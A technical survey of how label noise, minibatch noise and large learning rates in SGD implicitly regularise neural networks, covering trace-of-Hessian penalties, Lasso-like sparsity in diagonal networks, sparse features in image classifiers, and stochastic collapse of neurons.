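A model that predicts the product u·v, with a target of 1, fits exactly whenever uv = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01). This is a diagonal network with a single coefficient, so if g is the prediction minus the perturbed label, each step again multiplies u² − v², which is twice the earlier product p·m, by 1 − (ηg)². Without label noise, g is zero at an exact fit and the weights don't move. With label noise, g² averages about σ², so u² − v² shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step, while the ordinary gradient keeps uv close to 1. Weights that start at (2, 0.5) end up fluctuating around (1, 1). With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, u² − v² halves roughly every 7,000 steps. Doubling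 the learning rate reduces that to about 1,700 steps.

Although the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the weights drift towards a smaller u² + v². At an interpolator of this model, u² + v² is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, and so measures the total curvature of the loss.

### Why the trace falls

The same drift appears in any model trained with the squared loss

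$$L(\theta)=\frac1{2n}\sum_i\big(f_i(\theta)-y_i\big)^2$$

where f_i is the prediction for example i. The argument starts from the shape of the noise. At an interpolator the errors are zero, and the Hessian reduces to

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{\top}$$

Label noise adds a random combination of the same vectors ∇f_i to each step, with covariance (η²σ²/B)·H. This added noise is therefore largest in the directions where the loss curves most, and zero in directions that leave every prediction unchanged.

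Next, consider how far the weights shake. In a direction with curvature a, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηa and adds noise with variance η²σ²a/B. The variance s of the displacement stops changing when

$$s=(1-\eta a)^2 s+\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\lambda}{2-\eta a},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

For a small learning rate, s is about λ/2 in every curved direction. Steep directions receive more noise, but the gradient also pulls the weights back faster.

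The last step is to average the loss over this shaking. A displacement with variance s in a direction with curvature a raises the average loss by ½as. Summed over all directions, the increase is (λ/4)·tr H. The curvature changes from one interpolator to the next, so this extra term has a gradient of its own, and an average step moves the weights by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\lambda}{4}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H=-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4B}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

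The ordinary gradient counteracts any part of this push that would worsen the fit. It does not oppose movement along the set of interpolators, so the small pushes add up in those directions. For the model with two weights, the formula again gives a rate of η²σ² per step.

Because each push is of order η², a noticeable change takes on the order of 1/η² steps, whereas the shaking settles in about 1/η steps. Blanc and colleagues proved that an interpolator attracts the weights only if it is a local minimum of the trace among interpolators. Their proof covers η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move only about η^0.4. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps. They tracked the interpolator that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, which separates the slow movement from the fast shaking. Their result is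 exact only in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero.

A lower trace can mean a lower rank. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random linear measurements, writing it as UUᵀ, where U was also 100-by-100. Averaged over the measurements, the trace of the Hessian in this problem is proportional to the trace norm of UUᵀ, the sum of its singular values. The researchers started from the identity matrix, which has full rank. Training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it. This took much longer than fitting the training data, and the time grew as 1/η².

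### What sets the strength

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, carried the argument over to larger learning rates by keeping the factor 2 − ηa in the variance. They found that SGD with label noise behaves like training on the penalised loss L + λR, where

$$\lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},\qquad R=-\frac1{2\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\log\!\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2}H\Big)=\sum_i\Big(\frac{a_i}{4}+\frac{\eta a_i^2}{16}+\frac{\eta^2a_i^3}{48}+\dots\Big)$$

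and the a_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Starting near an interpolator, training reaches the neighbourhood of an approximate stationary point of this penalised loss in a number of steps that is polynomial in the required accuracy. The learning rate must stay a fixed margin below 2/ℓ, where ℓ is an upper bound on the sharpness at interpolators. A stationary point need not be the best one, so the theorem does not guarantee the smallest possible penalty.

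λ doubles if the label variance or the learning rate doubles, or if the batch size halves. Momentum m multiplies λ by 1/(1 − m), which is 10 for the common value of m = 0.9.

Unlike the other settings, the learning rate also changes R. For an eigenvalue at a tenth of the stability threshold 2/η, the penalty is 5% higher than the small-rate value a/4. At half the threshold it is 39% higher, and at nine tenths it is 2.6 times as high. As the sharpness approaches 2/η, R becomes almost proportional to the sharpness alone. This matters for sparsity because, in the diagonal network, Even and colleagues linked a small trace to a small L1 norm, but low sharpness to coefficients spread over many features. Raising the label variance with the learning rate fixed is therefore a better way to strengthen the push towards sparsity. The drawback is that the weights keep fluctuating by an amount of order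 √λ, so the fit gets rougher as the penalty gets stronger.

Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could move a ResNet-18 away from bad interpolators on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or data augmentation. They started one run from a full-batch GD solution with 76% test accuracy, and another from a solution with 48%, produced by Liu and colleagues' method of training first on random labels. Both solutions fitted the training set perfectly, so ordinary SGD would have stayed at them. When the researchers flipped each label at random with probability 0.2, training left both solutions. It matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights in the first case and came within 1% of it in the second. Higher learning rates gave stronger regularisation, and test accuracy rose as the trace fell. The experiment did not measure sparsity.

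Label noise is unusual in that a fixed penalty can describe its effect. For other noise, Damian and colleagues showed that the weights still drift locally as if under a penalty on curvature, but how strongly that penalty counts each direction can change as the weights move. They constructed an example in which ordinary minibatch SGD cycles forever. No fixed penalty can describe such a run, because the penalty would have to keep falling and yet return to its starting value.

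### From the trace to the Lasso

In a diagonal linear network, where β_j = u_j v_j, the derivative of a prediction with respect to u_j is v_j times the input, and the derivative with respect to v_j is u_j times the input. At an interpolator the trace is therefore

$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\sum_j h_j\,(u_j^2+v_j^2)\;\ge\;2\sum_j h_j\,|\beta_j|$$

where h_j is the mean square of feature j in the training set. The two sides are equal when u_j and v_j have the same size. Label noise evens out the two weights, as in the earlier example, and then the only way to lower the trace further is to move to an interpolator with a smaller weighted L1 norm.

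The weights h_j can change which features the solution uses. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 2, the ordinary L1 penalty is smaller for (0, 1) than for (2, 0). Here h is (1, 4), so the weighted norms are 4 for (0, 1) and 2 for (2, 0), and label noise selects (2, 0), which is equally sparse but uses the other feature. Rescaling every feature to the same mean square makes the weights equal, so both methods favor the same solution.

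Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, proved a precise version of this for β_j = θ_j², which allows only non-negative coefficients. They used the exact gradient over all n examples, perturbed every label independently, and studied a continuous-time model of the training. Its solutions fluctuate around the minimum of

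$$\frac1n\,\lVert X\beta-y\rVert^2+\mu\sum_j h_j\,\beta_j,\qquad \mu=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where the rows of X are the training inputs. This is a weighted Lasso, and μ takes the place of its coefficient. The penalty of Damian and colleagues gives the same objective for small learning rates when the batch is the whole training set.

The theorem needs a condition on the data, similar to the ones that the ordinary Lasso needs: the useful features must not predict the unused ones too well. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, the outcome then depends on how μ compares with the true coefficients:

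- If μ is below about twice the smallest non-zero coefficient, every unused coefficient goes to zero exponentially fast. The useful ones stay within about √μ of the Lasso solution, which is itself about μ/2 below the truth.
- If μ is above about twice the largest coefficient, all coefficients go to zero.
- The theorem does not cover values in between, where the Lasso solution may include the wrong features.

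In an experiment with 40 examples, 100 features and 4 non-zero coefficients, GD and SGD both failed to recover the sparse solution from the chosen starting point. With label noise, both succeeded and showed no visible difference, which suggests that the label noise made the effect of the batch noise negligible.

The settings were η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.001, so μ was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At that strength the Lasso shifts the useful coefficients by only about a millionth, while the fluctuations are about 0.0016. The theorem's convergence rate implies that an unused coefficient needs around four million steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Raising σ² to 1 would cut this to about 4,000 steps, but the fluctuations would grow to about 0.05. An ordinary Lasso solver with the same μ reaches the same solution without fluctuating around it.

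Label noise removes training's dependence on a small initialisation. Li and colleagues proved that with label noise, on the order of r·ln d examples are enough to learn r useful features out of d, however large the initial weights are.

### Why the shape of the noise matters

Adding Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight is a simpler way to make gradients noisy, but it works much less well. HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Shape Matters*, using the example of a single weight that starts at 1 and has no gradient. If every step adds a random number of fixed size, the weight wanders further and further away. If every step multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.99, so after 2,000 steps it is typically about 0.00004. Its mean is still 1, but only because a few runs reach enormous values. Noise proportional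 to the weight thus tends to trap it near zero, because the noise fades as the weight shrinks.

When a model has many weights, the noise on each weight has to be proportional to that weight's own size. HaoChen and colleagues note that if the noise scales with the overall size of the weights but is the same for every weight, small weights get too much noise and large ones too little, which weakens the effect.

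For coefficients of the form v_j², SGD with label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule provably recovers the true sparse coefficients, even from a large initialisation. At first, a high learning rate lets the noise shrink all the weights. A lower rate then lets the useful weights grow back while the noise continues to shrink the others, and a final cut in the rate removes the remaining error. The proof requires extremely strong noise. For 100 features and weights that start at 1, each label has to be perturbed by about 10,000 or more, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the true coefficients are 0 or 1. The later result of Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues does not require such strong noise.

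The second result concerns spherical Gaussian noise, which has a constant size and is equal in every direction. With at most a third as many examples as features, the weights never settle into a stable distribution, even when the true coefficients are all zero. In that case the flattest interpolator is correct, but the set of slightly sharper ones is so large that the weights spread out over it. In a test with the image classifier VGG19 on the CIFAR-100 dataset, adding label noise to large-batch training improved validation error by around 15%, enough to match small-batch training. Spherical noise with the best-tuned variance improved it by around 2%.

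In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) studied private training, in which engineers add Gaussian noise so that a model reveals little about any one training example. They found that Gaussian noise made a diagonal network sparser, but they had multiplied the noise added to each weight by the weight itself and by the square root of the training loss. They state that Gaussian noise of constant size would make the weights diverge in this network, which agrees with HaoChen and colleagues.

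| Noise in the gradient | Proportional to each weight? | Continues at an interpolator? | Result in the diagonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch noise | Yes | No | Often sparser than GD, but depends on the initialisation |
| Label noise | Yes | Yes | Sparse even from a large initialisation |
| Minibatch noise plus the scaled Gaussian noise of Sander and colleagues | Yes | No | Sparser than with minibatch noise alone |
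| Spherical Gaussian noise | No | Yes | Weights spread out without limit |

Like minibatch noise, the scaled noise shrinks the effective initialisation. In Pesme and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the shrinkage is proportional to s_j, the mean square of feature j. Adding noise of relative strength κ replaces s_j with s_j + κ². For κ = 0.5 and features with variance 1, this makes the logarithm a quarter larger for the same area under the loss curve.

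A drawback is that independent noise on every weight also pushes the solution in directions that the training inputs do not span. Sander and colleagues showed that this moves the result away from the sparse interpolator, and that the shift grows with κ. In their runs, which used the set-up of Pesme and colleagues with an initialisation of 0.1, the gain at κ = 0.5 outweighed the shift, and the solutions were closer to the truth than those of SGD. More noise will not always help, because the shift can offset the gain.

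They used Gaussian noise of constant size on ImageNet, with a classifier of 25 million weights. Smaller batches still gave better accuracy than larger ones, even though the added noise was larger than the gradient. This is evidence that minibatch noise remains beneficial when a lot of other noise is added. It does not show that the Gaussian noise helped, and they did not measure the classifier's sparsity.

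### Two trained layers

The results on sparse regression rely on each coefficient having its own weights. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a network in which all neurons share the inputs. Neuron i multiplies the input x by a weight vector w_i, and a second weight a_i scales its output in the prediction. They started from the usual large random weights, where a wide network can fit the data while its weights hardly move. Training in this regime, called the lazy regime, does not produce sparse solutions.

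Training with label noise goes through two phases. In the first, the weight vectors shrink. One step on an example x changes the difference between the squared weights of the two layers by

$$-\eta^2g^2\Big[(x\cdot w_i)^2-a_i^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2\Big]$$

where g is again the prediction minus the perturbed label. This is the same calculation as in the model with two weights. The second-layer weights start much smaller than the first-layer vectors, so the bracket is usually positive and the vectors get shorter. The time that Zhang and colleagues derived for leaving the lazy regime is again proportional to 1/(η²σ²). In a simulation they switched the label noise on and off every 5,000 steps. The vectors shrank while it was on and stopped shrinking while it was off, which is good evidence that the noise was the cause.

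The second phase begins once all the weights are small, as if training had started from a small initialisation. The neurons then turn towards the direction of the true solution and grow until the network fits the data. This makes the first layer nearly rank one but does not remove neurons. Zhang and colleagues proved the second phase for plain GD, without label noise. They also assumed enough training examples that only one linear function fits them, so the proof concerns how the network arranges its weights, not which interpolator it finds.

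In a practical test, ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, without momentum or weight decay. Separate runs flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels at random, with new flips drawn at every step. Test accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary SGD. The trained networks were then pruned with a method that merges similar features and needs no retraining. At the same fraction of remaining parameters, the networks trained with label noise kept higher accuracy.

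Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of sparser solutions, but counting near-zero weights or duplicate features would have been more direct evidence. The networks trained with label noise were also more accurate before pruning, which could account for part of the gap. Leaving out weight decay isolates the effect of the noise, but the baseline then has no explicit penalty. The experiment therefore cannot show whether flipping labels makes a network easier to prune than ordinary weight decay does.

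## Image classifiers trained with large learning rates

Ordinary minibatch noise fades as a network fits its training data. A large learning rate can delay the fit, so the noise continues without anyone perturbing the labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that this is how large learning rates make image classifiers sparse.

The usual recipe for training image classifiers is to keep the learning rate high for many epochs and then cut it. The training loss stabilises soon after the start and drops quickly after the cut. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay but no momentum or data augmentation, test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Longer plateaus gave lower test error even though the training loss did not fall during them, so the weights must change in some useful way during that time.

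### SGD as GD with noisy labels

Take the squared loss with one example per step, and write r_i for the error on example i, the prediction f_i minus the label y_i. If SGD draws example k, it changes the weights by −η·r_k∇f_k. GD uses the average of r_i∇f_i over all n examples instead. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the SGD step is exactly a GD step on the labels y_i + ξ_i, where

$$\xi_i=r_i\ \text{ for } i\neq k,\qquad \xi_k=-(n-1)\,r_k$$

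The new labels make every error zero except the one on example k, which becomes n·r_k. Averaging over n examples then leaves r_k, as in SGD. Suppose there are four training examples and every error is 0.5. The labels of the three examples that SGD did not draw move by 0.5, so their errors become zero. The fourth label moves by −1.5, so its error becomes 2, which gives 0.5 when averaged over the four examples.

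Since every example is equally likely to come up, the perturbations average to zero. Their total variance is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2=2n(n-1)\,L(\theta)$$

where L is the training loss. If training shrinks every error tenfold, the variance falls by a factor of 100. But if the loss stays at some level δ, the variance stays constant too, and SGD behaves much like GD with label noise of fixed strength. With batches of B examples, η/B takes the place of η.

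The identity is exact, but fixed label noise only approximates it. Even on a perfectly level plateau, the noise on each label is proportional to the error on that example, so badly fitted examples get more noise, whereas ordinary label noise treats all examples alike. Image classifiers also usually train on the cross-entropy loss rather than the squared loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the noise from cross-entropy has the same key properties.

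### Why the loss stops falling

On a quadratic loss, GD converges below the threshold and diverges above it, so a plateau would require a learning rate exactly at the threshold. Other losses allow a whole range of rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove this for SGD in a model with a single weight θ, which predicts xθ² when the target is x. One step on input x gives

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma\,\theta\,(1-\theta^2),\qquad \gamma=\eta x^2$$

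Near the exact fit at θ = 1, each step multiplies the weight's deviation from 1 by about 1 − 2γ, so the weight settles there only if γ is below 1. With γ = 1.1, the deviation grows at first, but the cubic term limits the growth, and the weight eventually alternates between about 0.81 and 1.12.

In the general result, the inputs vary between a and b, and the learning rate lies between 1/a² and 1.25/b². If the weight starts between 0 and 1, the loss always stays between two positive bounds, and the weight eventually jumps from one side of the fit to the other at every step, whatever order SGD draws the examples in. Such learning rates exist only if the largest input is less than about 12% bigger than the smallest. The model has nothing to make sparse, so it explains why the loss plateaus but not why the plateau helps. In deep networks, the plateau has been observed but not proved.

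### What the noise might do to the features

For the plateau, Andriushchenko and colleagues propose a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion with a random part:

$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta\delta}\;\Phi(\theta)^{\top}dB$$

The first term is gradient flow. In the second term, B is a set of n independent random walks, one for each training example, and Φ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the weights. Each column of Φ shows how strongly one weight affects each prediction. The noise on that weight has size √(ηδ) times the norm of the column.

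In a diagonal linear network, this makes the noise on each weight proportional to its partner weight, and such noise drives unneeded coefficients to zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that in any network, the noise similarly shrinks the columns of the Jacobian, while the gradient preserves those needed to fit the data.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian column for a neuron's output weight lists the neuron's activations on the training examples. The columns for its incoming weights have a zero for every example on which the neuron is inactive. Both kinds of column have smaller norms when the neuron is active on fewer examples. Neurons that respond to the same examples are also expected to align, so that several neurons compute a single feature.

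The conjecture has no proof for such networks. Near an interpolator, label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all squared column lengths divided by n, but the plateau is far from any interpolator. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, in *SGD vs GD*, proved a result that also holds away from interpolators, for linear networks with two trained layers. They put the weights of both layers into one matrix W with a row for each hidden neuron. Gradient flow keeps the determinant of WᵀW constant, so a matrix that starts with full rank keeps it. In a continuous-time model of GD with label noise of variance δ, the determinant shrinks as

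$$\det(W_t^{\top}W_t)=\det(W_0^{\top}W_0)\;e^{-2\eta\delta k\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}X)\,t}$$

where k is the number of outputs, X contains the training inputs divided by √n, and t is the number of steps times η. More noise or a larger learning rate speeds up the decline, whatever the initial weights.

A determinant close to zero only means that at least one singular value is close to zero. If there are fewer hidden neurons than inputs and outputs combined, the determinant is zero from the start, so the formula gives no information. For one output and uncorrelated inputs, Varre and colleagues found a stronger mechanism, in which the noise pushes the singular values apart and the small ones shrink further. This supports the idea that steady noise simplifies a network, but the result is about the rank of the weights, and linear neurons have no zero activations to count.

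### Testing the equation

Andriushchenko and colleagues simulated their equation for the small networks described below, taking ten times as many steps as SGD, each a tenth the size. At each point, they took the noise level from the loss of an actual SGD run, multiplied by a constant chosen for each network to match SGD's training curve. The rank of the Jacobian and the number of active features fell about as much as under SGD, but neither fell when the noise term was left out.

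Noise of this shape can make small networks sparser even when the steps are small. The simulation does not predict the strength of the noise, because it requires the loss from a finished SGD run. The simulation also did not include deep networks, where calculating the Jacobian at every step would take too much compute.

Zhang and colleagues trained another image classifier, a deep network called WideResNet, on 64 CIFAR-10 images using GD with and without label noise. With label noise, the weights of the first layer steadily shrank. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism, although smaller weights do not necessarily mean fewer active features.

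### The feature sparsity coefficient

Because the Jacobian of a deep network is too large to work with, Andriushchenko and colleagues use the feature sparsity coefficient, the average fraction of a layer's activations that are distinct and non-zero. Neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 are duplicates and count as one. If four of ten neurons are active on an image and two of those four are duplicates of each other, the image contributes 30% to the average. Despite the name, a low coefficient means a sparse layer.

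The researchers merge duplicate neurons when measuring sparsity because of an experiment with two-dimensional inputs. They trained a two-layer ReLU network, starting from large weights, on the outputs of a smaller "teacher" network. The neurons hardly moved with a small learning rate, but with a large one they gathered along the few directions that the teacher used. Most of these neurons were still active, so counting zeros would have missed the change.

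The coefficient does not distinguish a layer whose neurons are mostly silent from one whose neurons are mostly duplicates. It also does not show how many neurons an engineer could delete, because different images may use different neurons.

### From twelve points to DenseNet-100

To isolate the effect of SGD and the learning rate, Andriushchenko and colleagues used no weight decay or other explicit penalty in their main experiments. They compared runs that differed in the learning rate or in how long it stayed high.

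The simplest ReLU network had 100 neurons and was trained on a one-dimensional regression task with 12 points, which Blanc and colleagues had used to study label noise. The learning rate rose gradually and then dropped, after 2% of the training steps in one run and after 50% in the other. The loss levelled off at about 0.3. The run with the longer plateau learned a much simpler curve, with only a few straight segments, and had a much lower feature sparsity coefficient. During training, the network first became simpler and only then fitted the points.

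The next network had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each and learned from 50 examples. The teacher had the same number of layers but only 2 neurons in each, so a sparse solution existed. Andriushchenko and colleagues cut the high learning rate after 10%, 30% or 50% of training, and also trained with a constant medium rate for comparison. Keeping the high rate for longer gave a lower test loss and lower coefficients in both hidden layers. Differences in fit to the training data cannot explain this result, because all runs reached a training loss of about 0.001.

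The largest experiments used DenseNet-100, an image classifier in which layers pass their outputs to many later layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Without momentum or data augmentation, test error on CIFAR-100 was about 60% with a small learning rate and 35% with a large one. Near the end of the network, the feature sparsity coefficient was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. A ReLU neuron whose input is positive as often as negative is active half the time, so the networks trained with small learning rates were hardly sparse.

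The coefficient kept falling while the learning rate stayed high, both in the middle of the network and near its end. The same happened with momentum and standard data augmentation, and in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. With a small learning rate, the early and middle layers of ResNet-18 stayed very close to their random starting weights. Part of the difference between the large-rate and small-rate networks may therefore come from how poorly the small-rate networks learned, and the difference could be smaller between two well-trained networks.

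### Does sparsity improve accuracy?

In these experiments, test error and the feature sparsity coefficient fell together, but Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether one causes the other on natural images. Later experiments suggest that sparse activations are not the main cause of the lower test error.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, confirmed that large learning rates make activations sparser in many combinations of networks and datasets. They mostly kept the learning rate constant until the network fitted all the training examples, so the effect does not require a sudden cut in the learning rate. Some learning rates improved test accuracy and let the network keep more of its accuracy after pruning, but were too low to make the activations sparser. They conclude that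 sparse activations are a by-product of large learning rates rather than the cause of the other benefits.

The order of these effects shows that accuracy can improve without sparser activations, but sparsity could still contribute to accuracy at higher learning rates. The activation measures also count duplicate neurons separately, so they would not detect neurons that merge before any become inactive.

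Sparsity can also change while accuracy stays the same. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) writes each weight of a network as a product of several factors. A small network trained this way with too low a learning rate did not become sparse, but it generalised as well as a version trained with a large learning rate, which was 99.4% sparse.

Sparse activations can accompany bad predictions. Liang (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, describes "neural shattering", in which GD with a large learning rate produces neurons that have large weights but are active on very few inputs. In Liang's example, the mean squared error was about 1.1. Such a neuron can have short columns in the Jacobian because its large weights affect the Jacobian only on the few examples where it is active, so shrinking the columns would not reliably prevent shattering.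 The example used GD, so it does not show how often minibatch noise causes shattering.

### Noise or the learning rate itself?

When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network with full-batch GD, which has no gradient noise, the loss also levelled off, but the solution was much less sparse than with SGD and the test loss did not improve. This agrees with the earlier finding that GD at large learning rates penalises the useful coefficients most.

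Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2022), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, tried the opposite, keeping the noise but not the large learning rate. They divided the learning rate by ten and used each batch for ten steps in a row. If the gradient changes little over those steps, together they move the weights about as far as one large step, including the random part. On CIFAR-10, they compared three ways of training a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, a method that rescales activations within each batch:

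- a learning rate of 0.01
- a learning rate of 0.001, with ten times as many epochs
- a learning rate of 0.001, with ten steps on each batch

The first gave the best model and the second the worst. Repeating the batches narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the paper concludes that a large learning rate has benefits beyond amplifying noise.

The label-noise identity suggests another possible explanation, because the noise depends on the training loss as well as the learning rate. Repeating batches compensates for the smaller learning rate but does not keep the loss high. If the loss fell sooner at 0.001, the noise would have weakened sooner too. In the simulations of the small networks, small steps were enough when the noise level was taken from a large-rate run. The large learning rate may therefore matter mainly because it keeps the loss from falling, but neither experiment tests this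 in a deep network.

A large learning rate can change the solution even without minibatch noise. Mohtashami and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.001 with repeated batches for 20 epochs, then switched to full-batch GD. At a rate of 0.01, the loss spiked and the weights moved to a different region from the one they approached at 0.001. The weights stayed on the new path even when the rate returned to 0.001 after 400 steps. These experiments did not measure whether the new region contained sparser solutions.

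### Setting the learning rate

For some networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues could not find a constant learning rate that produced a plateau. They used warmup, which raises the rate gradually, to avoid early divergence in the twelve-point network, the network with 10 neurons per layer and DenseNet-100. Engineers usually add warmup to make training faster or more stable, but here it also increases the noise, which strengthens the push towards sparsity.

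In the twelve-point experiment, the warmup coefficient sets how far the learning rate climbs. When the rate stayed high for half of training, raising this coefficient from 400 to 500 stopped the network from fitting all the points. The training loss remained at about 0.3 even after the rate dropped. The loss also plateaued at that level in the successful run, so a loss of 0.3 could mean either useful simplification or a network that will never fit. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this failure over-regularisation, because the learning-rate schedule limits which functions the network can learn.

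The length of the plateau is easier to adjust. In the experiments, a longer plateau gave sparser features at the same learning rate. An engineer could track the coefficient during training and cut the learning rate once the coefficient is low enough, although the features may change again while the network fits the data.

Large learning rates work best within a narrow range. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many fixed rates and then continued with a small one. They kept the overall size of the weights constant, because in networks with normalisation layers a change in weight size also changes the effective learning rate. Training converged at low rates, plateaued at intermediate rates, and left the network guessing at random at very high rates. Only the lowest intermediate rates, just above the convergence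 threshold, consistently led to the best final accuracy. After training at one of these, the choice of the later small rate did not affect accuracy, whereas after training at higher rates it did, and accuracy was worse.

In one task, each example had 16 features, and any one of them was enough to classify it. Networks trained with a low initial learning rate relied about equally on all 16 and learned none of them well. Networks trained with a rate just above the threshold relied on one feature much more than the others. At still higher rates, this specialisation weakened and accuracy fell.

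On CIFAR-10, the corresponding change was a strong reliance on medium-scale image detail, which also peaked just above the threshold. This is sparsity of input features, not of activations. A network can use few input features and still have many active neurons, so the result does not contradict the DenseNet measurements, but it shows that a larger learning rate does not always make a network more selective.

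Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest finding the threshold by binary search, since the training loss either falls to a low level or gets stuck within the first few epochs. The search can be approximate, because an initial rate that is too high can still give good accuracy if it is lowered gradually through the useful range. The threshold shifts somewhat with the number of epochs, and data augmentation makes it less distinct by making the training set harder to fit. In a conventional setup with momentum, weight decay and augmentation, initial rates just above the threshold gave about 95% test accuracy, as good as a standard schedule. The method helps an engineer find a learning rate that gives good accuracy, but not choose how sparse the network will be.

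## Neurons that vanish or merge under gradient noise

Besides making activations sparser, gradient noise can make whole neurons redundant. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this happens. All of a neuron's weights can shrink to zero, or two neurons can become identical. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function.

### Invariant sets

With most common activation functions, including ReLU, a neuron whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero outputs zero on every example. The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, and every term in the gradients for the incoming weights and bias is multiplied by an outgoing weight, so all the gradients are zero. The neuron therefore stays at zero whichever examples SGD draws and whatever the learning rate.

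Two neurons in the same layer with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights receive the same gradient on every example. Each step changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. Together they compute the same function as one neuron with outgoing weights twice as large.

An invariant set is a set of weight values that SGD can't leave once it is inside. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 invariant sets in which one neuron is zero and 130,816 in which two neurons are identical. With residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, the weights have to be zero or identical in both layers.

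Training starts from random weights, which almost never lie in one of these sets. Full-batch GD can't leave the sets either, so the contribution of noise is to pull the weights towards them from outside.

### Why noise pulls a weight to zero

Close to an invariant set, the gradient and the gradient noise both shrink in proportion to the distance from it. For a single weight θ and an invariant set at zero, the simplest model is geometric Brownian motion:

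$$d\theta=\mu\,\theta\,dt+\zeta\,\theta\,dB$$

Here μ is the rate at which the average gradient pushes the weight away from zero, ζ is the strength of the noise, and B is a random walk. In a short time dt, the weight changes by a factor 1 + x, where x = μ dt + ζ dB. The logarithm of this factor is about x − x²/2, and x² averages ζ² dt, so

$$d\ln\theta=\Big(\mu-\frac{\zeta^2}{2}\Big)dt+\zeta\,dB$$

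The noise adds a downward drift of ζ²/2 to the logarithm of the weight. If ζ²/2 is larger than μ, the logarithm falls without limit and the weight goes to zero.

The weight in the earlier example, multiplied at random by 1.1 or 0.9, shrank for the same reason, but no gradient opposed the noise. Noise can also shrink a weight that the gradient is pushing up. If the gradient makes a weight grow by 1% per step and the noise adds or subtracts 20%, one step up and one step down together multiply the weight by 1.21 × 0.81, or about 0.98, so in a typical run the weight still shrinks towards zero.

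For any smooth loss with one weight, Chen and colleagues prove that an invariant set at zero attracts the weight if

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0)>0$$

where L'' is the curvature of the training loss and D measures the gradient noise, which is proportional to η/B. The curvature can be negative if the noise is strong enough, so the weight can settle at a local maximum of the loss.

### A weight between two minima

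The loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at zero. With noise proportional to the weight, training follows

$$d\theta=(\theta-\theta^3)\,dt+\zeta\,\theta\,dB$$

Near zero, the cubic term is negligible, so μ = 1. The weight therefore collapses to zero when ζ²/2 exceeds 1, or ζ exceeds about 1.41. The loss at zero is 0.25, compared with 0 at either minimum.

The noise affects the weight well before this threshold. For a positive start and ζ below 1.41, the weight eventually has a distribution proportional to

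$$\theta^{\,2/\zeta^2-2}\;e^{-\theta^2/\zeta^2}$$

For ζ below 1, the weight's distribution peaks at √(1 − ζ²), which is 0.87 for ζ = 0.5 and 0.44 for ζ = 0.9. For ζ between 1 and 1.41, values near zero are the most likely, but the weight repeatedly moves away from them.

Chen and colleagues simulated the same kind of loss with minima at ±√1.5, where the predicted threshold is about 1.73. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 50 noise levels. The share of runs that ended within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero rose abruptly at the predicted threshold.

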